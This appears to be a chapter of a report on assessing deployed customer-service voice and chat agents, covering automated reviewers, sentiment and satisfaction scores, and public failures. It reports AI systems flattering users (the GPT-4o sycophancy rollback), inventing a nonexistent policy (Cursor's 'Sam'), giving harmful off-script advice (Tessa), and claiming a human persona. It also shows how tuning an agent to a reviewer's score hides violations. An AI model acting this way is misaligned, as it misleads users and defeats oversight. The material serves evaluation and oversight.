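The judges agreed with the linguists about as well as the linguists agreed with each other. The first column slightly overstates this agreement, because when the linguists disagree, the judge can still match one of them. Only the speech measure requires the judge to listen to the audio. High agreement on faithfulness shows that the judge interprets the evidence much as a person does, but if both work from a transcript with a wrong letter, they will agree on the wrong verdict.

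Commercial tools have begun to accept recordings. A notice reposted in itelio's *Microsoft Copilot Studio* said that Microsoft's agent-building software would evaluate voice agents from text versions of their conversations starting in May 2026. In November, Microsoft's *Audio Evaluation for Voice Agents* introduced four evaluators that use the recording itself, along with tool calls and results when available.

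Microsoft tested the task-completion evaluator on more than 1,000 simulated airline, retail and telecom calls from τ-Voice. The tasks are demanding for voice agents, which complete only 26 to 38 per cent of them under realistic sound conditions, while GPT-5 completes 85 per cent in text, according to QCon AI's *Benchmarking Voice Agents in the Wild* (2026). The evaluator's verdict matched the reference label on 79.8 per cent of calls when it received audio and tool records, and on 79.5 per cent when it also received a transcript. Two identical runs gave different verdicts on 8.1 per cent of calls.

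Adding a transcript to the audio made almost no difference. Microsoft reports no result for the transcript and tool records without the audio, which is the comparison a buyer needs. Microsoft also removed calls whose outcome the evaluator couldn't have determined from the evidence it had. If the evaluator's error rate is the same on live calls, it would wrongly fail about one successful call in five, which is far too many for people to check.

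*Evaluating Real-Time Voice Agents* (2026), a survey, found that only 5 of 21 benchmarks that test task outcomes use recordings of real people. A company could measure what audio adds on its own calls by having people listen to and label a few hundred recordings, then running the same automated reviewer with the transcript alone, the audio alone and both. The sample should include calls that ended politely, because unnoticed misunderstandings are likely to be in those calls.

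## Sentiment and satisfaction scores as safety signals

Many companies also score how callers felt about the call. A sentiment score estimates how positive or negative a speaker's words or voice are. In a satisfaction survey, callers rate the call afterwards, usually from 1 to 5. For predicted satisfaction, a model estimates that rating from the transcript. All three concern the caller's reaction, so they can show that a call went badly only if the caller noticed the problem.

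### Scoring words, voice and change

The simplest way to score sentiment from words is to count those that appear on lists of positive and negative terms. Such lists ignore context. *What sentiment analysis can't see* (Potteiger, 2026) cites earlier research in which about three quarters of the words on a standard negative list were not negative in financial documents. On an airline's phone line, "cancel" is usually just a request. Trained classifiers and LLMs use the whole sentence and make fewer such mistakes, though they can still misclassify sarcasm and understated complaints.

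A program scores a voice by measuring features such as pitch, loudness, speaking rate and pauses. A classifier trained on labelled recordings then estimates emotion from these measurements. Loud, fast speech indicates excitement more reliably than it indicates the cause, since delighted callers talk this way as well as angry ones. A poor connection or a naturally flat voice can also distort the score.

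A reviewer can score each caller turn and track how the scores change. It should leave out the agent's turns, because an always courteous AI agent would raise every average. The table gives invented scores, from −1 to 1, for the refund call and a second call. In the second call, the agent also mishears the code but reads it back, so the caller can correct it.

| Caller's turn | Refund call | Call with a correction |
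|---|---|---|
| Explains that the flight is cancelled | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Gives name and date of birth | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Spells the code, or corrects it | 0.0 | −0.7 |
| Chooses a refund | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Says goodbye | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| **Average** | **0.14** | **0.00** |
| **Last turn minus first** | **1.1** | **1.1** |
| **Largest fall between turns** | **None** | **0.7** |

The refund call has the better average score, although only the second caller's refund goes to the right booking. The change in score from first turn to last is the same for both calls. Only the largest drop in score identifies the turn where the agent misheard, and only in the call where the caller noticed.

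### Agreement with customers' ratings

Potteiger compared sentiment and predicted satisfaction on 70,450 support chats from an online fundraising platform. GPT-5.4 labelled the tone of each customer's messages as positive, neutral or negative, and estimated the customer's satisfaction from 1 to 5 in a separate prompt. Customers had rated 3,911 of the chats themselves, and 355 of those ratings were 3 or lower. The table shows how well each measure matched the customers' ratings.

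| | Predicted satisfaction | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the customer's rating | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| Low ratings found | 31% | 30% |
| Flags that were right | 51% | 29% |
| Other chats wrongly flagged | 3% | 7% |

Both measures missed about seven in ten of the dissatisfied customers, but predicted satisfaction wastes less of the staff's time. To find about 110 low ratings, people would have to read roughly 215 chats flagged by predicted satisfaction or 370 flagged by sentiment. Sentiment did slightly better for health organisations, though. Potteiger's employer, Dimension Labs, runs the platform that produced both scores and has an interest in showing that companies need more than sentiment.

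The study's main finding is that tone and predicted satisfaction disagree in 44 per cent of chats. About four fifths of those chats combine a neutral tone with a high satisfaction score, which is weak evidence of a conflict because someone who writes neutrally may well be satisfied. Only about 8 per cent of all chats contain a real contradiction, a negative tone with high predicted satisfaction.

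In one of the more worrying cases, a customer wrote civil messages about a refund that wouldn't go through, then rated the chat 1 and called it "too convoluted". GPT-5.4 had predicted a rating of 4. The neutral label covered 40 per cent of all chats, including some with customers who had given up without complaining.

*Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings* (Hong and Potteiger, 2026) reports a higher correlation of 0.65 between GPT-4.1's predictions and customers' ratings at a consumer-goods company. The company's 8,880 conversations included recorded voice calls, but this correlation comes only from chats. In about a fifth of the chats compared, the prediction differed from the customer's rating by at least two points. Excluding those chats raises the correlation to 0.91, but Hong and Potteiger acknowledge that removing a model's largest errors after the fact doesn't validate it.

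GPT-4.1 also gave separate scores for satisfaction with the agent, the outcome and the product, and for the customer's effort. These scores correlated so closely (0.84 to 0.94) that adding them to the overall score didn't improve the prediction. A company therefore shouldn't treat a high "outcome satisfaction" score as independent evidence that the outcome was right.

For voice agents, *Testing the Testers* (2025) compared the satisfaction scores of three testing platforms with human ratings. The correlations were 0.66, 0.70 and 0.76, and the best platform was off by about half a point on average on a five-point scale. The human ratings came from outside listeners, not from callers' own survey answers, so both scores can be high when the caller was dissatisfied.

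### Who answers surveys, and when

Only about 6 per cent of customers left a rating in each of Dimension Labs' two studies. On the fundraising platform, those who did had slightly longer chats and were somewhat more positive than the rest, in both tone and predicted satisfaction. At the consumer-goods company, the average satisfaction score was 3.62 for surveyed conversations and 2.91 for all conversations. If the first figure comes from customers and the second from GPT-4.1, as the paper's wording suggests, part of the gap may arise because the model gives lower scores than customers do. Still, surveyed conversations scored higher in both studies, which suggests that surveys overstate satisfaction.

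If 6 per cent of the airline's callers answered a survey, 100,000 calls would produce about 6,000 ratings. Only about 30 would come from the 500 callers affected by a serious violation, assuming they were as likely to answer as anyone else. Many of those 30 ratings would be high, because a survey sent straight after the call reaches people before they can discover the problem. The refund caller would probably give a 5 that evening and a 1 three weeks later. When an agent promises something, the airline would learn more by waiting until the promise is due and then asking whether it was kept, for example whether the refund arrived.

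### What frustration can reveal

Despite these weaknesses, a sudden change of tone is a useful clue to miscommunication. If a caller has been calm for ten turns and becomes sharp just after the agent repeats a booking code, the agent may well have the code wrong. The automated reviewer can point a human reviewer to that turn. The caller may also be upset for another reason, such as remembering the holiday they have just lost.

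Sentiment scores can also reveal a new fault that affects many calls, even if no rubric question covers it. Suppose the airline's sentiment tool is as accurate as the one in Potteiger's study, flagging 30 per cent of dissatisfied callers and 7 per cent of the rest. If a broken payment page makes an extra 10 per cent of callers dissatisfied, the share of calls flagged as negative rises by 10 × (0.30 − 0.07), or 2.3 percentage points. With about 3,300 calls a day, random variation in that share is about half a point, so the fault would show up within a day.

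A fault that upsets an extra 2 per cent of callers would raise the share by only about half a point, which could look like chance on any one day but would be noticeable over a month. Comparing calls about the same kind of request makes a small fault easier to find. It also helps rule out other causes, such as a storm that cancels a hundred flights and worsens callers' mood however well the agent performs.

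Sentiment scores often miss problems that customers report calmly. In Potteiger's data, customers described a specific problem in about 53,900 chats, but their tone was negative in only a quarter of them. A company that looked only at negative chats would miss most of these reports. Support staff solved many of the problems, so not all of them were failures.

### Sentiment against harm

A caller who doesn't know a promise is false has no reason to be upset by it, whereas a correct refusal can make a caller furious. The table shows the four combinations for the airline.

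| | Harm | No harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Caller sounds pleased** | The refund call: a false promise and a refund filed on a stranger's booking | The agent files the right refund and gives the right date |
| **Caller sounds upset** | The agent wrongly refuses a refund that the caller knows is due | The agent correctly refuses a refund on a non-refundable ticket |

Sentiment works as a safety signal only for calls in the lower-left and upper-right cells. The refund call is a false pass, and the correct refusal is a false alarm. A privacy breach can also be a false pass, because the harmed person may not be on the line. For example, a caller who tricks the agent into disclosing someone else's booking details will sound content.

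How well the airline can detect harm from sentiment depends largely on how many affected callers notice a problem. Suppose that one in five of the 500 affected callers realises during the call that something is wrong. The tool marks 60 per cent of those callers and 9 per cent of all others as negative. It would flag 96 of the 500 violations and miss the other 404, while also flagging 8,955 compliant calls. A flagged call would be about twice as likely as a random call to contain a violation, but the chance would still be only about 1 in 94.

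A company can make this worse by adjusting its agent to raise the score. On refund calls, the quickest way to improve sentiment is to promise the money sooner. If the airline tests two versions of its agent and keeps the one with happier callers, it may keep the one that promises a refund in 5 days instead of 20.

### When people approve of harmful answers

The best evidence that users can approve of harmful responses comes from chat assistants. People often ask these assistants for advice about their own lives, so they can enjoy agreement for its own sake, and no script limits what the assistant may say. The results show how approval can fail as a measure, but not how often it fails on service calls.

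In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used in training. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

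Before the update's release, automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to launch because of the positive response from users. It began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release. In an earlier statement, copied in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

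OpenAI gives no figures and describes its explanation as an early assessment, so it is unclear how much the ratings contributed to the model's behaviour. The evidence is clearer that OpenAI let user approval outweigh the testers' doubts when it decided to launch.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for a subtler kind of harm in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chat assistant, from one week in December 2025. They used Claude models to identify conversations with the potential for "disempowerment", in which the assistant might leave someone with false beliefs, make moral judgements for them, or take over personal decisions such as what to write to a partner. Severe potential for false beliefs was the most common severe category, found in about 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076 per cent).

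The researchers also classified the disempowerment potential of more than 500,000 other interactions that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Interactions with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of disempowerment had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

The pattern changed when there were signs that the harm had actually happened. Approval was still above average when users appeared to have adopted a false belief. It was well below average when they had acted on the assistant's advice or accepted its moral judgement against their own values, probably because the signs of these harms often included regret. Approval stayed high unless people recognised the harm, which is the difficulty with the refund call.

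The study is observational, and people choose which conversations to rate, so it can't show whether the same users would have preferred a less harmful answer. The classifier was also imperfect. More than 95 per cent of its severity ratings were within one level of a human rater's, but the scale has only four levels.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three controlled experiments, with a total of 2,405 people, that directly compared reactions to sycophantic and non-sycophantic answers. In two, participants imagined being in a dispute in which online commenters had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the commenters. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns, and the researchers randomly assigned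 them a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic version.

After the live chats, people with the sycophantic version rated themselves 25 per cent more in the right than the other group did and were 10 per cent less willing to make amends. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes, where people rated themselves 43 to 62 per cent more in the right and were 21 to 28 per cent less willing to make amends. People still rated the sycophantic answers as better. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), a preprint covering two of the three experiments, reports that quality ratings for those answers were 9 per cent higher in both experiments.

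One of the experiments also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like. The tone made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. The harm came from what the reply said, so scoring how friendly it sounded would not have detected the harm.

People don't always prefer more flattery. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), participants rated replies to personal and work conflicts that ranged from critical to extremely flattering. Ratings of trust and competence rose as replies went from critical to neutral or mildly supportive, then fell when they became sycophantic. Satisfaction scores may therefore drop when flattery is very obvious but not when it is moderate.

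Training on approval doesn't always make a model worse. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which scores answers during another model's training. Anthropic had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. On 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering answers, choosing the answers it scored highest didn't substantially change the rate of disempowering ones. Signals other than raw approval may have prevented an increase, but they weren't enough to reduce the rate substantially.

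As in these cases, a false refund date pleases the caller at once and does its damage later. But an airline caller will eventually find out whether the refund came and may then complain, whereas someone whose chatbot wrongly took their side in a quarrel may never find out that it was wrong.

### Sentiment as one signal among several

A company could fairly reply that it never meant sentiment scores to prove a call was safe, and that it also checks the script, the tool log and the outcome. In that case, sentiment scores have to be judged by what they add to those checks.

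Sentiment adds little to the search for individual violations that the other checks missed. In the earlier example, the airline's reviewer passed 96,590 calls, 75 of which contained serious violations. If these missed violations upset callers as often as other violations do, people would have to listen to about 600 negative calls to find one, compared with almost 1,300 passed calls chosen at random. About 60 of the 75 violations would be in calls that sentiment didn't flag.

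Sentiment is more useful for finding faults in the rules. Suppose the script makes callers repeat their date of birth after every transfer. An agent that follows it passes every script check and may still process a refund correctly, but callers will be annoyed. Confusingly written policies and long delays that the rubric doesn't measure can also annoy callers without failing a check. To find these problems, the company should look for groups of negative calls about the same subject and have people listen to a few from each.

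The company should keep sentiment out of the pass mark, so that an agent doesn't fail for a correct refusal that angers the caller. It should also investigate unexplained improvements in sentiment. If callers asking about refunds become happier after an update to the agent, the airline may have fixed a problem, or the agent may have started promising the money in 5 days.

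## Live deployments, reported failures and the limits of adherence

Companies already use post-call review on AI agents that talk to real customers. 3CLogic's *Your Voice AI Agent Is Live. Can You Prove It's Performing?* describes the company's software for reviewing the voice agents it also sells. After each call, the software scores the agent from 0 to 10 on resolution, sentiment, compliance, accuracy and the goal of the call, and gives its reasons. It then combines these scores into one weighted figure that managers can follow over time. The company using the agent writes the criteria in plain language and can set different ones for a billing agent and an IT support agent.

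3CLogic contrasts this with staff who listen to 1 or 2 per cent of calls and find a problem weeks later. It promises detection within hours, with "no sampling, no review queue". If a company takes this literally, nobody listens to the calls that passed, so it will never learn how many failures the software misses. Neither this account nor the product's announcement gives a detection rate, from 3CLogic or anyone else. Microsoft and Infinitus have published accuracy figures for their automated reviewers, but each company ran its own test.

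### Checking claimed actions

3CLogic says in its announcement that its software can determine whether an agent actually completed an action it told the caller it had taken, such as submitting a case or updating a ticket. The company doesn't describe the method. Any such check has to identify the claim in the transcript, find a matching entry in the system that handles the case or ticket, and confirm that the system accepted the request.

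As in the refund call, the matching entry may still be on another customer's booking. Other claims are about the future. When an agent says a colleague will ring back tomorrow, a review straight after the call can confirm only that the agent created the task. The airline would have to check again after the deadline to find out whether anyone rang.

### People who read the agent's output

Some organisations have people read everything the agent passes on. EMMA is a voice agent that answers the phone at some general practitioners' (GP) surgeries in England. It asks callers what they need and sends the surgery a written request, and a member of staff decides what happens next, according to *Talking to a computer when you ring your GP* (2026), a report by the local patients' organisation Healthwatch Doncaster.

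Staff who work from these requests notice some of the errors. Cellan-Jones reports in *Dear AI EMMA -You're fired!* that a patient called Peter appeared as "Pizza" at one London surgery. But staff don't get a useful request when a caller gives up. One patient in South Yorkshire rang in serious pain, and the system couldn't understand her and kept repeating itself until she was in tears. When she explained her symptoms, it told her to go to A&E (the hospital emergency department). She hung up, but the call is recorded as answered in the surgery's figures.

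Healthwatch Doncaster found that EMMA and similar systems improved only where somebody read the output, reported mistakes, asked for changes and checked that they worked, which it describes as realistically a full-time job. The surgeries where the systems went well had someone doing this, while those still struggling after six months did not. This comparison is based on staff and patient reports, not measured error rates.

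3CLogic's software lets a company compare a new version of an agent with the old one, before and after release, and return to the old one if the scores get worse. Confirmed failures are also worth keeping as tests. The airline could test every new version with a simulated caller who spells a booking code over a noisy line. It should change the code each time, so that nobody fixes the agent for R4TBQ9 alone.

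The number of failures a company finds also depends on how carefully it looks for them. Sinch, which sells communications software, surveyed 2,527 executives in January. Seventy-four per cent said their company had rolled back or cancelled a customer-facing agent after a governance failure, as IT Brew reports in *AI customer communications agents have a governance problem*. Among companies that called their own safeguards fully mature, the figure was 81 per cent.

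Sinch's explanation, quoted in ITPro's *AI agents aren't cutting it in customer service*, is that the most advanced companies see failures sooner. That is plausible, but the survey can't rule out other explanations. Companies with mature safeguards may run more agents and so have more to shut down, or they may have built the safeguards after a failure.

### Tuning the agent to the reviewer's score

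A company that scores every call will try to raise the score, but the score can rise without the agent's conduct improving. 3CLogic encourages companies to raise their scores, saying that teams can tune an agent faster when they see the effect of each change.

Sometimes the cause is luck. Suppose the airline tries ten equally good versions of its agent on 1,000 calls each, and the reviewer flags 3.4 per cent of each version's calls in the long run. The version with the fewest flags will show a rate of about 2.5 per cent on average. The airline can correct for this by scoring that version again on new calls.

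Reviewing new calls doesn't help if the reviewer consistently misses some violations. For example, it might flag an agent that promises a refund "within 5 days" but pass one that says "you'll have it before the weekend". Staff read the flagged calls, rewrite the agent's instructions and keep whichever version gets the fewest flags. Without anyone intending it, this process removes the violations the reviewer detects but leaves those it misses. The table shows an invented, extreme example for 100,000 calls.

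| | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Serious violations flagged | 425 | 25 |
| Serious violations missed | 75 | 475 |
| False alarms | 2,985 | 2,985 |
| Flag rate | 3.41% | 3.01% |
| Recall | 85% | 5% |

The flag rate has fallen, but the agent still commits 500 serious violations. Correcting the flag rate with the Rogan–Gladen formula and the old recall of 85 per cent now gives an even more misleading estimate of about 12 violations in 100,000 calls.

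The airline therefore needs a check that isn't used for tuning. Human reviewers could listen to 2,000 random calls handled by the new version, without seeing the automated verdicts. They would find about 10 violations, whereas the corrected flag rate predicts almost none.

Later records also help, such as whether the caller received the refund and how many callers rang again about the same refund. A second automated reviewer with a different rubric is cheaper than human listeners, but it is no longer independent once staff use its scores to choose between versions of the agent.

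A warmer tone can also raise 3CLogic's combined score, because that score includes sentiment, though a company can choose to give sentiment little weight.

### When the script is wrong

Several public failures show that even a reviewer that measured adherence perfectly would pass some harmful conversations. Customers and outside testers exposed these failures. Failures that companies catch themselves seldom reach the news, so these cases don't show that internal review never works. Public accounts don't describe what review, if any, the companies ran, so any claim about which check would have caught each failure is an inference.

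In February 2026, people who phoned the Australian supermarket chain Woolworths complained that its AI assistant, Olive, talked about its mother. One caller gave a date of birth, and Olive said its mother was born in the same year. Woolworths said a staff member had written the birthday replies several years earlier to make Olive more personal, and that the company had removed them after customer feedback (RNZ, *Australian supermarket giant reins in AI assistant claiming to be human*, 2026). The more serious allegation, that Olive claimed to be a real person, comes from a social-media post.

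If Woolworths is right, Olive was following its script, and an adherence review would have passed the birthday replies. A question that doesn't depend on the script, such as "Did the agent claim to have a family or a personal past?", would have flagged them. An article from the University of Sydney (2026) also reports that Olive got the prices of basic items wrong, which a reviewer would need the price list to catch.

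Air Canada's chatbot made a more costly mistake. In November 2022, on the day his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked it about bereavement fares. It told him that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to a page on the airline's website that gave the opposite policy. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied for the reduced fare six days after the chatbot's answer.

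The following February, after Moffatt sent a screenshot of the answer, an airline employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. It also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another.

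An automated reviewer could have compared the answer with the policy page the same day. It is less clear whether a review of adherence alone would have caught the mistake, because Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it was using. The chatbot went off script if it invented the answer, but followed its script if somebody at the airline had written it. In the second case, other customers with the same question may have received the same wrong advice.

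Tessa, a text chatbot for the US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), gave invented answers and may also have had a faulty script. Its designers built it to give only prewritten replies. In May 2023, Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder for years, asked it for help. Tessa told her that she could lose 1 to 2 pounds a week and should eat no more than 2,000 calories a day.

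NEDA took Tessa down less than 24 hours after Maxwell provided screenshots, according to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023). Cass, the company that ran the chatbot, had added a feature that used generative AI to write new answers. NEDA said nobody had told it about the change, while Cass's chief executive said the contract covered it.

TheWrap's *Eating Disorder Chatbot Taken Down After Giving Weight Loss Advice* reports that NEDA withdrew the chatbot for using "off-script" language. When an agent has a fixed list of approved replies, a very simple program can detect such language by comparing each reply with the list and flagging any that isn't on it. This check would have flagged the first answer the chatbot's new feature wrote.

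The same program might have missed an earlier problem. In October 2022, the head of another eating-disorders organisation took screenshots of Tessa telling her to choose "healthy" snacks over "unhealthy" ones, which she considered an example of the thinking that harms people with eating disorders. Cass's chief executive says this text was part of the script, but a leader of the original design team denies that her team wrote it. If the text was in the script, the reviewer would have needed a separate rule against dieting advice. People who understand the illness would have to write that rule, since a general-purpose reviewer might not flag advice to choose healthy snacks.

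According to Gizmodo, Maxwell pointed out that outsiders couldn't tell how many of Tessa's 2,500 users had received harmful advice. If Cass kept the conversations, it could have used automated review to find similar answers and had specialists check them.

### When the script is silent

In April 2025, users of Cursor, a programming assistant made by Anysphere, found that switching devices logged them out. When they asked why, "Sam" replied by email that this was expected under a new login policy. Sam was an AI agent, and the policy didn't exist. eWeek quotes the email as saying Cursor was "designed to work with one device per subscription".

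The agent's invented answer came to light when a user posted about it on Hacker News and Reddit, as Goldman explains in *A customer support AI went rogue* (2025). Some users reportedly cancelled their subscriptions. A co-founder apologised for the incorrect answer and said the company was investigating a bug that logged people out.

Sam's instructions probably had nothing about these logouts, since the company was still looking for the cause. If so, a review that only checked for required steps would have found nothing wrong. A reviewer could have caught the invented rule by checking every rule the agent stated against a list of policies, but only if the list was complete. With an incomplete list, a reviewer can't tell an invented rule from a real one that isn't listed, so it will either flag many true statements or let some false ones through.

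The company could also group conversations by subject. A sudden increase in reports of the same unexplained logout suggests a fault, whatever the agent told customers.

The script can also omit an obvious follow-up question. At the Gordon House surgery in London, EMMA asked callers the questions from the practice's online form and recorded their answers. When a patient said "I need medication", it didn't ask which medication, so staff had to contact the patient to find out. A review based on the form could still score that call as fully adherent. It would be more useful to check whether staff could act on the request without contacting the patient again.

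A company can't write a rule for every situation, but it can tell the agent what to do when no rule applies, such as admitting that it doesn't know and passing the question to a person. The reviewer can then check whether the agent did this. For Sam's email, it could check whether the instructions explained the problem and, if they didn't, whether the agent said so.

### When leaving the script is right

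An airline passenger halfway through an identity check might say that her husband has collapsed. The agent should abandon the check and tell her to call an ambulance. But if the script has no rule for emergencies, an adherence review will fail that call for its missing steps and pass one where the agent asks for her date of birth and carries on with the refund.

In a less dramatic case, Judith Butterfield, 71, tried five times after a stroke to book an appointment at a surgery near Doncaster but couldn't get past its AI receptionist, EMMA, according to NR Times' *Stroke survivor 'upset and frustrated' that AI receptionist couldn't understand her* (2026). The stroke had left her speech fragmented and affected her right side. EMMA asked her not to use the speakerphone, which she needed because she could hold the handset with only one hand, according to The Next Web's *AI receptionists seem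 like a dangerous idea*.

That request may be sensible for most callers if it makes their speech clearer, but the agent should have dropped it for Butterfield or transferred her to a person. She registered with another practice, and the surgery has since stopped using EMMA.

A reviewer that scored each of her calls separately might have passed them all, if the agent asked its questions and gave its standard instructions. Linking calls from the same number would have shown five attempts without an appointment. A program can link calls without analysing what was said, and this might also have found a patient in Healthwatch Doncaster's report whose answers the system failed to understand on four separate calls.

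Strict adherence can also conflict with honesty. The ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre, discusses an AI assistant that made cold calls about property. Professor Burgess, a researcher at the centre, says such systems can be instructed to stay in role and not deviate from the script, so they may struggle to identify themselves when someone asks directly. An agent that admitted it was an AI despite such an instruction would lose marks for adherence. So would the agent that phoned health insurers, if it ignored its instruction to confirm that it was human.

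An automated reviewer can allow for justified departures from the script by recording what the agent skipped and why, then sending the call to a person for review. It shouldn't excuse every departure that has a stated reason, because a caller could invent an emergency to avoid the identity check. The airline's agent should tell the passenger to call an ambulance without checking who she is, but it should still check before disclosing her booking.

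### Escalation rules and separate checks for harm

A company can reply that these are faults in particular scripts, not in adherence scoring. If the airline's script requires the agent to stop and give the emergency number whenever a caller reports an emergency, an agent that abandons the identity check to do so is following it. The company can also check for harm separately. NHS North East London (2026), for example, tells GP practices they must carry out clinical safety assurance for an AI receptionist.

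This reply is largely right about EMMA. Surgeries can choose how many times a patient must ask for a person, which words trigger an immediate transfer and which phone numbers bypass the agent. Healthwatch Doncaster found that many surgeries didn't know they could fix such problems. Most had never thought to check whether callers without a smartphone or internet access would reach a person. Suppliers said these callers would not, unless the surgery set the system up to transfer them.

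An escalation rule works only if the agent recognises the situation the rule covers, and the callers who most need a person may be those the agent understands least. One remedy is to base the rule on the failure itself, for example by transferring anyone whose answers the agent has failed to understand twice. The agent must still detect that it has failed. If it confidently mishears "chest pain" as something harmless, neither a rule for medical emergencies nor one for repeated failures will trigger a transfer.

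More sensitive rules cause more unnecessary transfers. Suppose 100 of the airline's 100,000 callers report an emergency, and the agent transfers 90 of them along with 2 per cent of everyone else. That produces 1,998 unnecessary transfers, about 22 for each emergency transferred. The airline might accept this, but a busy surgery may not have the staff to handle the extra calls. At Gordon House, so many frustrated patients learned to force a transfer that the phone queues came back, and the surgery decided to end its contract for EMMA.

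A separate check for harm depends on somebody having thought of the harm, and on the company's records containing evidence of it. For example, EMMA may have been right to tell the patient who hung up in tears to go to A&E, or it may give that advice to anyone who mentions severe pain. A clinician could judge the advice from a good recording, but only if the system had let the patient describe her symptoms properly. The recording also can't show whether she went. To find out, the surgery would have to notice that a call it had counted as answered had ended without an appointment, and then ring her.
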